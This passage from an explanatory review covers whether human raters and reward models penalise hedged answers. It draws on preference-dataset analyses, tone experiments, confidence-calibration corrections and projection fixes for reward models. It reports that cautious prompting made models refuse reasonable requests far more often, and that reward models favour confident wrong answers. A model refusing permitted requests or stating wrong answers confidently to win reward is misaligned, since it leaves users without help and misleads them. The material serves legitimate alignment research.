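Those calculations used invented votes. Researchers have also looked for a penalty on hedging in published preference datasets, which record real raters' choices. Most of the data show a penalty, but the paired answers usually differ in much more than hedging, and none of the datasets they examined records how raters interpreted the hedges.

### Counting hedges in chosen and rejected texts

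Zhou and colleagues examined the four datasets used to train a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. Two came from OpenAI: WebGPT, which has answers based on web searches, and a set of summaries. The third is Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" dataset of conversations with an assistant, and the fourth is a synthetic set of instructions and answers. The table shows how many texts contained a hedge or a strengthener, with the last column calculated from the other two.

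| Marker | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts | How often texts with the marker lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | 52.9% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 52.0% |

Per 10,000 pairs, 502 rejected texts and 447 chosen texts contain a hedge. The difference is statistically significant but very small, and texts with strengtheners were rejected almost as often as texts with hedges.

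Zhou and colleagues also compared the categories directly and found that raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than those with strengtheners. Raters chose plain texts 9% more often than those with strengtheners. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than generally drawn to certainty.

If "9% less often" means a split of 45.5 to 54.5, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of about 0.18. If it means 91 hedged choices for every 100 plain ones, the gap is about 0.09. Both are far below the 0.85 that a 70–30 split produces. But with the drift penalty β at 0.1, the ideal solution would still multiply the odds of a plain statement by about 6 in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

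The three comparisons aren't very consistent with each other. Plain texts beat strengthened ones by 9%, and strengthened ones beat hedged ones by 8%. If each category had a single score, plain texts should beat hedged ones by about 17%, but the actual margin is 9%. The comparisons probably draw on different mixtures of tasks, so part of each result may reflect the tasks rather than the wording.

The labels in the synthetic dataset may not come from human raters, so a count over all four datasets may not measure only human preference.

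Hedged answers may also have been worse. When Zhou and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to nine language models, answers with hedges were right 32% of the time and answers with strengtheners 53%. Suppose a rater always picks the right answer and flips a coin when both are right or both are wrong. With those accuracies, the rater would choose the strengthened answer

50% + (53% − 32%) / 2 = 60.5% of the time.

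That margin is larger than the one in the preference data, and it would arise even if annotators didn't dislike hedging. The real margin from correctness would probably be smaller, since models tend to hedge on hard questions, where the competing answer is also more likely to be wrong. But Zhou and colleagues report no control for answer quality, so we can't tell from their counts how much of the difference comes from the hedge itself.

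### Uncertainty among the other features of an answer

Later studies try to separate hedging from some of the other differences between answers. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) analysed seven preference datasets without choosing in advance which features to look for. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then broke these differences into 32 features, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model read pairs in which a feature was strong and described that feature in words. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length constant.

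| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| Helpful and Harmless | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's circumstances | +1 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

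Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two models. PRISM and Community Alignment contain conversations about values, and the Reddit data come from people's reactions to forum posts.

These effects are much larger than the imbalance in the word counts, but most of the features cover more than hedging. An answer that "deflects" leaves the question open, while "it probably opened in 1869" is hedged but still answers it. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their data would exclude the Suez question. They measured something closer to a dislike of evasive advice and opinions.

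PRISM's raters disliked answers that expressed uncertainty instead of answering, but they also disliked definitive opinions, which suggests that they wanted balanced answers with some substance. Some raters explicitly praise caveats. One Community Alignment rater, comparing answers about the language level a job required, preferred one that gave a level for most positions and added that senior roles "may" need a higher one. The rater complained that another answer was too strict.

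Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, took a more direct approach. They asked an LLM judge which of two answers acknowledged its limitations or uncertainty more, and which made more confident statements, then compared the judge's choices with people's votes in 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations. Their measure, called strength, is

strength = (2 × agreement − 1) × share of pairs where the judge saw a difference

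Here, agreement is how often the human voter preferred the answer the judge had picked. Strength was −0.05 for acknowledging uncertainty and +0.10 for confident statements. If the judge saw a difference in uncertainty in half the pairs, −0.05 means that people chose the more uncertain answer in 45% of those pairs. If the judge saw a difference in every pair, the figure is 47.5%. The preference for structured formatting was stronger, at +0.17. Each strength figure measures one trait without adjusting for the others, so an answer that sounds confident may have won because it was longer or more accurate.

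Findeis and colleagues found that PRISM's raters favoured confidence about as much as Chatbot Arena's did, but Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's raters disliked definitive opinions. Both findings could be right if people want a chatbot to be confident about facts but neutral on contested issues such as abortion. In that case, a single measure of the "penalty on hedging" across a whole dataset would hide two opposite preferences.

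Community Alignment also records which rater gave each label. Movva and colleagues used this to estimate a separate effect of each feature for each rater:

log-odds of choosing answer A = α + β(rater) × feature + γ × length difference

They assumed that β follows a bell curve across raters, with standard deviation τ. A large τ means that raters respond very differently to the same feature. Raters differed most over formatting, with a τ of 0.42 for paragraphs instead of lists, compared with 0.22 for the feature with the next-highest τ. Raters as a group strongly preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The same method could measure how much raters differ in their reaction to hedges, but it couldn't distinguish those who dislike "probably" from those who take it to mean a low probability, because both would have a negative β.

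### Asking models to sound assertive or cautious

Existing pairs differ in ways researchers can't fully control, so Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of the answers in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They asked five language models to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer "how to" questions. In a hidden instruction, they told the model to respond either in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Other instructions asked for simple or complex language, and a baseline had no added instruction.

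The experiment produced 1,500 responses and 7,200 annotations. To keep one judgment from influencing another, one group of people rated overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and how complex each response was. The researchers also checked 300 of the responses themselves.

Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, so differences in one account for about 46% of the variation in the other. The cautious responses received the lowest quality ratings. Hosking and colleagues note that assertiveness may raise quality ratings, but good answers may also seem more assertive. The second effect is likely because they asked raters how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and a clear, correct set of instructions is persuasive even if its author sounds modest.

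The error checks are more informative. The table gives the share of responses with factual errors, excluding those raters marked as refusals.

| Hidden instruction | According to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters judged the cautious responses the least accurate and the assertive ones the most accurate, but the researchers' checks gave the opposite order. Hosking and colleagues suggest that the cautious responses contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' percentages correspond to roughly 6 errors in 48 cautious responses and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Although their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, the raters missed far too many errors in the assertive responses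 for chance to explain.

Tone can therefore affect a preference label even if the rater doesn't dislike hedging, and regardless of how they interpret a hedging word. A rater may believe a false statement because it sounds sure, then honestly choose it as the more accurate answer. The reverse may also happen if a cautious tone prompts raters to look for mistakes.

However, as well as adding hedges, the instruction to be cautious raised the share of responses that refused a reasonable request from 3.5% to 24%. In an earlier part of the study, with 900 responses, refusals lowered overall scores more than any other type of error. Raters may therefore have given the cautious group low scores largely because many responses didn't do what the user asked. Any refusals included in the correlation would also strengthen it, since a refusal is likely to score low for both persuasiveness and quality.

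Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main comparison of error rates, though including them hardly changed the conclusions. The remaining cautious and assertive answers could still differ in content. When asked for a sloe gin recipe, the cautious version of one model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. The raters' instructions allowed "a poor quality attempt" at an answer, so a response like this might not count as a refusal. With refusals excluded, raters judged 14.6% of cautious responses to be partly off topic, compared with 3.9% of assertive ones.

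The study also offers early evidence about how training affects a model's assertiveness. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. Command 52B, which its developers had trained on preference scores without this kind of reinforcement learning, sounded more modest at the same quality. The models differ in many other ways, so RLHF may not have caused the difference. Still, the results show that people can rate a modest answer highly.

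### Pairs that divide the raters

An average effect doesn't show whether individual raters disagree about the same pair of answers. Measuring that disagreement requires several labels per pair, but most datasets publish only one label or a combined one. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref's 189 raters compared pairs of answers and marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 raters scored answers from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

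They call a pair diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless every rater gave a tie or only a slight preference.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

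kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement statistic is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The weighted version counts two significant preferences in opposite directions as a much larger disagreement than one rater's slight preference and another's tie. Both values are low. The public version of HelpSteer2 shows less of this disagreement because its developers removed the pairs that divided raters most, which Zhang and colleagues put back.

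The researchers then read a sample of 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. To test the categories, three of them independently classified another 50 pairs from each dataset. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, so they often disagreed about the causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
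|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |
| One kind of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Answering against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from people's differing tastes and needs rather than careless labelling.

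Hedging isn't one of the ten categories, so the study doesn't measure how much disagreement it causes. Some disagreements in other categories may still involve hedging. In one example of a disagreement over length, the question is whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. A 356-word answer lists things to consider, while a 53-word answer begins by saying that the choice depends on personal preference. Some raters may have objected to the shorter answer's lack of commitment rather than its length. In another example, about what a model can do, one answer calls a garbled sum impossible to evaluate, and the other offers "one possible interpretation".

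Hedging may also have been too rare to stand out. If hedges were as common in these datasets as in those where Zhou and colleagues counted them, at most 9.5% of pairs would have one in either answer. A sample of 100 pairs would then contain at most about ten such pairs, and hedging might matter in only a few of them. The number could be higher, since how often chatbots hedge differs between datasets.

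Expertise doesn't seem to produce very different preferences. Findeis and colleagues compared MultiPref's expert and non-expert raters with a GPT-4 Turbo judge. All of them favoured similar traits, though the experts did so less strongly. The groups differed most on traits related to length, formatting and formality, not confidence or uncertainty. But similar group averages don't rule out large differences between raters within each group.

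### What the instructions leave to raters

Raters could disagree about hedges simply because they haven't been told how to judge them. In their published instructions, Hosking and colleagues ask raters to score overall quality by whatever criteria they think important, and to imagine how happy they would be with the response as a user. The instructions for marking errors cover false statements and contradictions, among other things, but not whether a response sounds too sure or too doubtful. A rater who marks down every "probably" and one who welcomes it would both be following these instructions.

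Instructions can change what raters pay attention to. Hosking and colleagues also collected overall scores from raters who had just checked answers against a list of error types. These scores depended more on nearly every type of error than scores from raters who hadn't seen the list. So asking raters to check whether an answer's confidence is justified might make that matter more in their final choice. Zhou and colleagues recommend training raters to recognise a bias against uncertainty. They also consider reversing some labels in existing datasets, but warn that this could introduce new biases.

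*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a paper on collecting preference data more efficiently, includes a prompt for rating honesty that addresses hedges, though it appears to be written for an LLM judge rather than people. The rater checks whether the text's confidence matches its correctness, counts phrases such as "I guess" and "probably" as signs of uncertainty, and treats an answer without such signs as confident. Answers that state exactly which part is in doubt are rated above those that express vague doubt about everything.

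Human raters could follow similar instructions, but the prompt doesn't specify how likely a claim should be before "probably" suits it, so each rater would still apply their own reading. It also calls for comparing confidence with whether the particular answer is correct, so even a well-calibrated "probably" would usually seem underconfident. No published instructions appear to give human raters a probability for each hedge.

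### Pairs that differ only in the hedge

A cleaner test would show raters the same answer with and without a hedge. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how people judge a model's written reasoning, uses a suitable method. It changes only the words that express confidence, using, for example, "might" or "possibly" in one version and "definitely" or "obvious" in another. It assigns the tone at random, regardless of whether the reasoning contains an error, and checks that the changes don't also affect features such as length. Its neutral version includes "likely", which many other researchers would count as a hedge.

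Experiments on reliance suggest that first-person and impersonal hedges would need to be tested separately. According to *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a paper on how users prefer AI assistants to interact with them, Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that people who saw first-person hedges trusted the model less and were less inclined to follow it, but got more questions right themselves. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on these ratings. People's judgments of the model's honesty and competence didn't change either. If that carries over to preference labels, "I'm not sure, but it opened in 1869" and "It's not clear, but it opened in 1869" could receive different scores even from people who think them equally doubtful.

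Hedges can also lower ratings when they correctly warn readers that a claim may be wrong, as they did for wrong moves in the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues. A test of preferences should therefore include both true and false claims, so that a sensible reaction to such a warning isn't mistaken for a bias against hedging.

No published preference dataset appears to isolate the spread of readings. Pairs that differ only in the hedge would reveal its overall effect on votes, and detecting a split of 45.5 to 54.5 reliably would take about 1,000 independent votes. To find the cause, researchers would also have to ask each rater what probability the hedged and plain versions expressed. They could then fit

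log-odds of choosing the hedged answer = a + b × (reading of hedged answer − reading of plain answer)

A negative a would mean that raters avoid the hedged answer even when they read both versions as equally probable. A positive b would mean that raters who read the hedge as a higher probability are more likely to choose the hedged answer. Few people read "probably" as expressing the same probability as a plain statement, so estimating a would also require stronger phrases such as "almost certainly". Ratcliff and Wicke's 2023 scale, which measures how much people want to hear about uncertainty, could provide a separate check on whether a reflects taste.

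## Tests of how reward models score hedged answers

Raters in the published datasets chose hedged texts slightly less often than plain ones. A reward model trained on their labels could learn a penalty of that size or a very different one, because the hedge was rarely the only difference between the texts in a pair. Researchers can measure the penalty directly by having the model score the same answer with and without a hedge.

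### An early test on the opening words of answers

Zhou and colleagues tested the OpenAssistant reward model whose training data they had also examined. They gave it questions about the capitals of countries, each followed by only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". The test used 30 openings and 183 question-and-answer pairs. The table shows the average score for each kind of opening and the share of trivia players who relied on it.

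| Opening | Average reward | Players who relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | 86% |
| Strengthener | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedge | −1.86 | 10% |

The reward gap between plain and hedged openings is 5.9. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap predicts that raters would pick the plain opening 99.7% of the time, but the raters' votes in the training data correspond to a gap of at most 0.18. Part of the difference may come from the test itself. An unfinished sentence that names no capital is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's scores for it may mean little.

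Players trusted strengtheners about as much as plain statements, but strengtheners scored 3.2 points lower. If the score depended only on how probable the wording made a claim sound, "I'm certain it's" should score at least as high as "it's". Some other property of the wording, perhaps its emphasis or the extra words, must be lowering the score.

Zhou and colleagues also compared language models from before and after preference training. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers used more hedges than strengtheners, while the version trained with RLHF used more strengtheners. Llama 2 showed the same reversal, but its chat models had gone through both kinds of training, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A reward model like OpenAssistant's, which scores strengtheners 2.7 points above hedges, would also push a language model to choose strengtheners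 over hedges.

### Confidence as a number

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, used numerical confidence scores instead of hedging words. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test set in which one answer in each pair is known to be better, and added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to each answer. A prompt explained the 0-to-10 scale. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were random whole numbers from 0 to 3.

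When two copies of the same answer differed only in their stated confidence score, the reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, even if the answer was the worse of its original pair. When the better answer stated low confidence and the worse one stated high confidence, the models picked the worse answer much more often than they had without the confidence scores.

People have much less room to disagree about "2 out of 10" than about "possibly", so a reward model can penalise low confidence even without disagreement over what a word means. Leng and colleagues point out that ordinary preference data contain few explicit confidence scores, which makes it less clear where the models learned to do this. The models may have learned to penalise doubtful wording and then generalised to low scores.

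Leng and colleagues then tried two corrections that work with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for training a language model against a reward model.

The first correction, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. Each preference pair becomes four texts, because both the chosen and the rejected answer appear once with high confidence and once with low. The training program then lowers

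−log logistic(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log logistic(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

The first term is small when the reward model scores the chosen answer higher with high confidence than with low, and the second is small when it scores the rejected answer higher with low confidence than with high. Developers need no new labels to use this formula, but if both answers in a pair are wrong, it still trains the reward model to favour high confidence in the chosen one.

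The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. The program removes the confidence line, scores the bare answer as r, and compares r with m, a running average of recent scores. With the stated confidence s rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the language model receives

reward = r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5)

Suppose the running average is 1.0. Confidence then changes the reward for an above-average and a below-average answer as follows.

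| Score of the bare answer | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.5 | Confidence 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The formula rewards confidence in good answers and doubt in bad ones, but it never makes 70% the best confidence to state. The reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so a model does best by claiming full confidence if it expects an above-average score and no confidence otherwise. A penalty based on squared error would instead favour stating 70% for claims that are right 70% of the time.

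CommonsenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Results on it for one language model, Llama 3 8B, show the effect of each correction when the model answered without first writing out its reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| Standard PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| PPO with confidence prompts, reward model unchanged | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 |
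| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a number separates two groups. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

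Training with confidence prompts and an uncorrected reward model lowered AUROC to 0.511, so the model's stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Both corrections cut the calibration error sharply, but neither raised AUROC above its level before reinforcement learning. On these questions, they seem mainly to have lowered the model's overall confidence to match its accuracy. AUROC did improve on some of the other five datasets. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, were similar for standard PPO (8.00), PPO-M (8.05) and PPO-C (7.87).

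### One hedge, five reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of hedging. They wrote each answer both as "The answer is..." and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". The questions came from four multiple-choice sets covering school mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and mixed reasoning. They scored the answers with five reward models: three from Skywork, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested.

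They argue that a reward model capable of the task should score the four possible answers in this order:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

A hedge should therefore cost a little when the answer is right and help when it's wrong, but should never push a correct answer below a wrong one. The order doesn't say how large each step should be, and that determines when hedging pays. Let a be the cost of hedging a correct answer and b the benefit of hedging a wrong one. If a claim has probability p of being right, the plain version earns more on average when

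p × a > (1 − p) × b, or p > b / (a + b)

Suppose hedging lowers the reward for a correct answer by a and raises the reward for a wrong answer by b. If a and b are equal, a language model should hedge when its chance of being right is below 50%. If b is three times a, it should hedge when that chance is below 75%. The right cutoff depends on what people take "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to mean. A reward model could therefore rank answers in the right order and still train a chatbot to use the phrase at the wrong times.

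None of the five models came close to satisfying it. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Averaged over the models and question sets, the hedged correct answer scored higher than the plain wrong one only about 44% of the time, which implies about 66% without the hedge. A language model trained to maximize these scores would often receive a higher reward for a wrong answer stated confidently than for a correct answer with a hedge.

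The penalty for hedging varied by subject as well as by model. The Allen Institute's model scored a hedged wrong answer above the plain version of the same answer 6% of the time on mathematics questions and 63% of the time on general-knowledge questions. A single figure for a reward model's hedging penalty can therefore hide large differences between the kinds of questions used in training.

The OpenAssistant model had the smallest penalty, 9.4 points. When it ranked the plain answers correctly, it scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged one in about 70% of cases. This preference is much weaker than its scores for sentence openings suggested, which supports the suspicion that testing only the openings exaggerated the preference.

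The hedged version is also seven words longer, and in a separate test Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models give wordy answers lower scores. That test compared answers of about 170 and 480 words, so the seven extra words probably explain little of the drop. A more serious limitation is that the researchers used only one hedge, which combines an admission of doubt with "I think", and "probably" might have lowered the score much less.

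### Finding and removing a hedging direction

Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty without retraining the reward models. Just before a reward model produces a score, it represents the whole question and answer as a list of numbers, often thousands of them. A final layer multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Such a list can be treated as a point in space, and the correction rests on the idea that adding a hedge moves the point in roughly the same direction whatever the answer is about. The researchers find that direction as follows:

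1. Take at least 500 questions from each question set, separate from the ones used for testing, and write an answer to each with and without the hedge.
2. Run both versions through the reward model and save the final list of numbers, h, for each.
3. Average the lists for the hedged answers, average those for the plain answers, and subtract the second average from the first.
4. Rescale the difference to length 1. The result, p, is the hedging direction.

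They then remove from every new answer whatever part of its list lies along p:

new h = h − (p · h) p

Here p · h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The result measures how far the answer lies in the hedging direction.

An example with lists of two numbers shows the effect. Suppose the plain answers average (3, 1), the hedged answers average (0, 5), and the final layer's weights are (2, 1). The plain average scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 and the hedged average scores 5. The hedged average minus the plain average is (−3, 4), which has length 5, so p is (−0.6, 0.8). p · h is −1 for the plain average and 4 for the hedged average. Subtracting −1 × p from the plain average and 4 × p from the hedged average gives (2.4, 1.8) in both cases, so both now score 6.6. Differences between answers in directions perpendicular to p stay the same.

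The final layer only multiplies and adds, so developers could get the same scores by changing its weights once, in this example to (1.76, 1.32). This correction takes little compute and doesn't require access to the language model being trained.

The table shows each reward model's results before and after the correction, as simple averages over the four question sets. The middle column covers only questions where the model ranked the plain answers correctly.

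| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Plain correct answer beats hedged correct answer | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 9.4 → −3.6 | 70% → 59% | 34% → 46% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 99% → 63% | 5% → 60% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 97% → 68% | 13% → 64% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 95% → 72% | 26% → 70% |
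| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | 98% → 65% | 5% → 60% |

The correction almost eliminated the loss of accuracy, but the scores still don't follow the required order, in which plain correct answers always score higher than hedged ones. The four newer models nearly met this condition before the correction but violated it in 28% to 37% of cases afterward. The ordering of wrong answers improved but was far from fully fixed. The correction removed the average penalty for hedging, but it did not train the models to score hedges by whether they are appropriate.

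Even so, the corrected scores partly reflected whether the answer was right. On questions where a reward model had ranked the plain answers wrongly, it now scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version only 33% to 48% of the time, compared with 59% to 72% where it had ranked them correctly. The rest of the list probably holds some information about how plausible the answer is, which the large penalty on hedging had hidden.

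A single direction in the reward models' vectors seems to capture most of the difference between hedged and plain answers. Fein and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these vectors to tell the two apart, and its AUROC was between 0.81 and 1.00. After they removed that direction, a new classifier's AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

The correction had little effect on general accuracy. On RewardBench 2, where a reward model has to pick the best of several answers, accuracy changed by less than one point for the four newer models. The OpenAssistant model fell from 26.4% to 24.2%, but it was already close to chance. GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty expressed in 257 pairs of answers where the correction had changed which answer the reward model preferred. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.3 out of 10 and the previously preferred ones 2.4, so the direction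 affected ordinary hedging as well as the one phrase used to find it.

However, accuracy doesn't show whether the size of the scores has changed. For one Skywork model, the average gap between chosen and rejected answers on RewardBench 2 fell from 20.2 to 5.2. Reinforcement learning weighs reward gaps against the penalty for drifting from the reference model. With the same β, the corrected model would therefore push much less strongly towards good answers of every kind, so developers would have to adjust β as well.

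Removing the effect of stated confidence on scores altogether can also discard useful information. Fein and colleagues attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether the label each reward model scored highest went with correct answers. They used Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. Removing the directions for the three labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork's Qwen 8B model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in its Llama model, whose preference for "high" had evidently been partly justified. With half-strength removal, the Llama model's correlation stayed at 0.35.

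Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model with the corrected scores. They warn that fixing one bias can shift training pressure to another, because the features that reward models respond to are correlated. For example, training that no longer rewards a chatbot for leaving out hedges might reward it for adding them to everything.

### Reward models that predict disagreement

These tests give every answer one score, as if all raters judged it alike. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models' scores show which pairs of answers raters disagree on. They trained their own models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets for which they had individual raters' labels, and tested them on 500 unseen examples from each.

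One model trained to predict HelpSteer2's scores from 1 to 5 scored the two responses in a pair an average of 1.57 points apart when there was a clear winner, and 1.34 points apart when each response had raters who significantly preferred it. The average gap was 0.86 for pairs that most raters called a tie. The model therefore scored disputed pairs more like clear wins than like ties.

A small gap between two answers' rewards could mean that raters are indifferent or that they are evenly divided, so Zhang and colleagues adapted Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional method, which predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each answer's reward. The difference between two answers' rewards then follows a bell curve. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one up to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts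 the means and standard deviations until the predicted shares of these labels match the raters' own.

Suppose a plain and a hedged answer have the same mean reward. If the difference in reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts 68% ties and almost no significant preferences. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties and 45% significant preferences, split equally between the two answers. A standard reward model would score the answers equally in both cases.

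To detect disputed pairs, the researchers looked for a small difference between the means combined with large standard deviations. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen disputed pair is rated as more disputed than a randomly chosen agreed one. With a standard reward model, the only sign of a dispute is a small difference between the two answers' scores.

| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
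|---|---|---|
| Standard, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Standard, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Share of raters giving each score | not tested | 0.648 |

Standard reward models did slightly worse than chance. The best distributional models improved on them by about 0.16 on each dataset. The version with means and standard deviations predicted individual preferences as accurately as standard models did. The version in the last row predicts the share of raters who would give an answer each score from 1 to 5, and treats an answer as divisive if it is likely to receive both 1s and 5s.

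An AUROC of 0.65 means the detector ranks a disputed pair below an agreed one about a third of the time. Developers who used it to filter training data would discard many pairs that raters agreed on. Zhang and colleagues didn't test hedged answers separately, so it isn't known whether the method would detect disagreement over words like "probably".

### Counting hedges

Training can unintentionally change how a reward model scores hedged answers. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) studied whether reward models trained to favour harmful medical or financial advice would favour harm elsewhere. For comparison, they also trained a model on 1,000 harmless pairs in which the more polite answer was chosen. The polite answers happened to contain 37% more hedging words.

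The researchers then compared the reward gap in each of 799 other pairs of answers with the difference in the number of hedges. The correlation was 0.07 before the politeness training and 0.26 after it, so answers with more hedges had become more likely to score higher. The chosen answers were also friendlier in tone and 29% longer, so the model may have learned to favor those traits rather than hedging.

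The training raised the correlation but also shrank the reward gaps, whose standard deviation fell from 13.3 to 2.3, so each hedge didn't necessarily earn a larger reward. If the rank correlations behave roughly like ordinary ones, the change in reward associated with a given difference in hedges fell by about a third. Hedging counted for more only relative to everything else, including whether the advice was sound.

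Puri and Prakash started from the same Skywork Llama model that lost 27 accuracy points in the test by Fein and colleagues. Its scores for long advice answers had almost no relation to the number of hedges. Words such as "usually" and "might" are normal in medical advice, whereas "I'm not entirely sure" stands out in front of a one-line answer. The penalty evidently depends on which hedge a model uses and where.

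Some developers penalise hedges deliberately. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training a model to write detailed image captions. An AI judge checks the caption's claims against the image, and the reward falls with each error. A captioning model could avoid errors by writing "a red or brown awning", so the program counts phrases such as "possibly" and "might be" and multiplies the reward by

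e^(−c × excess hedges)

The excess is the number of hedges above an allowance that grows with the caption's length. If c is 0.1, for example, one excess hedge would lower the reward by about 10% and five would lower it by 39%.

The formula treats "possibly" and "might be" alike and ignores whether the doubt is justified. Suppose the judge compares ten details, the caption's reward is 0.8, and a serious error about the awning would lower it to 0.7. With c at 0.1, an excess hedge would lower it to about 0.72. Even if the hedge always prevented the error, the model would earn a higher reward on average by stating a colour outright whenever it had more than about a 24% chance of being right. The judge also counts hedging as an error when the image is clear, so an unnecessary hedge can lower the reward twice.

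### Why a penalty doesn't reveal its cause

Fein and colleagues hold the answer fixed, so their test shows that the wording itself changes the score. It doesn't show why the reward model learned to penalize hedges. The same penalty could arise because annotators read hedges differently, because they shared a dislike of them, or because hedged answers in the training data were more often wrong.

Some results suggest that differing readings of hedging words don't fully explain these scores. Reward models scored strengtheners below plain statements even though people relied on both about equally, and they penalised low confidence when it was given as a number on a stated scale. Disagreement about what the words mean could still add to a penalty that has other causes.

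Researchers could test whether differing readings of a hedge affect reward models by recording what probability each rater takes "probably" to mean, then fitting separate reward models to the labels of raters with high and low readings. If the differences matter, the model fitted to the low readers' labels should penalise "probably" more. Both groups would have to label the same pairs, since different questions might also lead to different penalties.

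## Language models as readers and judges of hedges

Using a single language model to compare all the answers eliminates disagreement between raters. The model also costs less than human raters and doesn't get fatigued. But it still has to interpret words like "probably", and it may rate hedged answers lower regardless of how it interprets them. Some researchers have tested models' interpretations by asking what probabilities hedging words convey. Others have had models judge the same answer with and without a hedge.

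### The numbers models give

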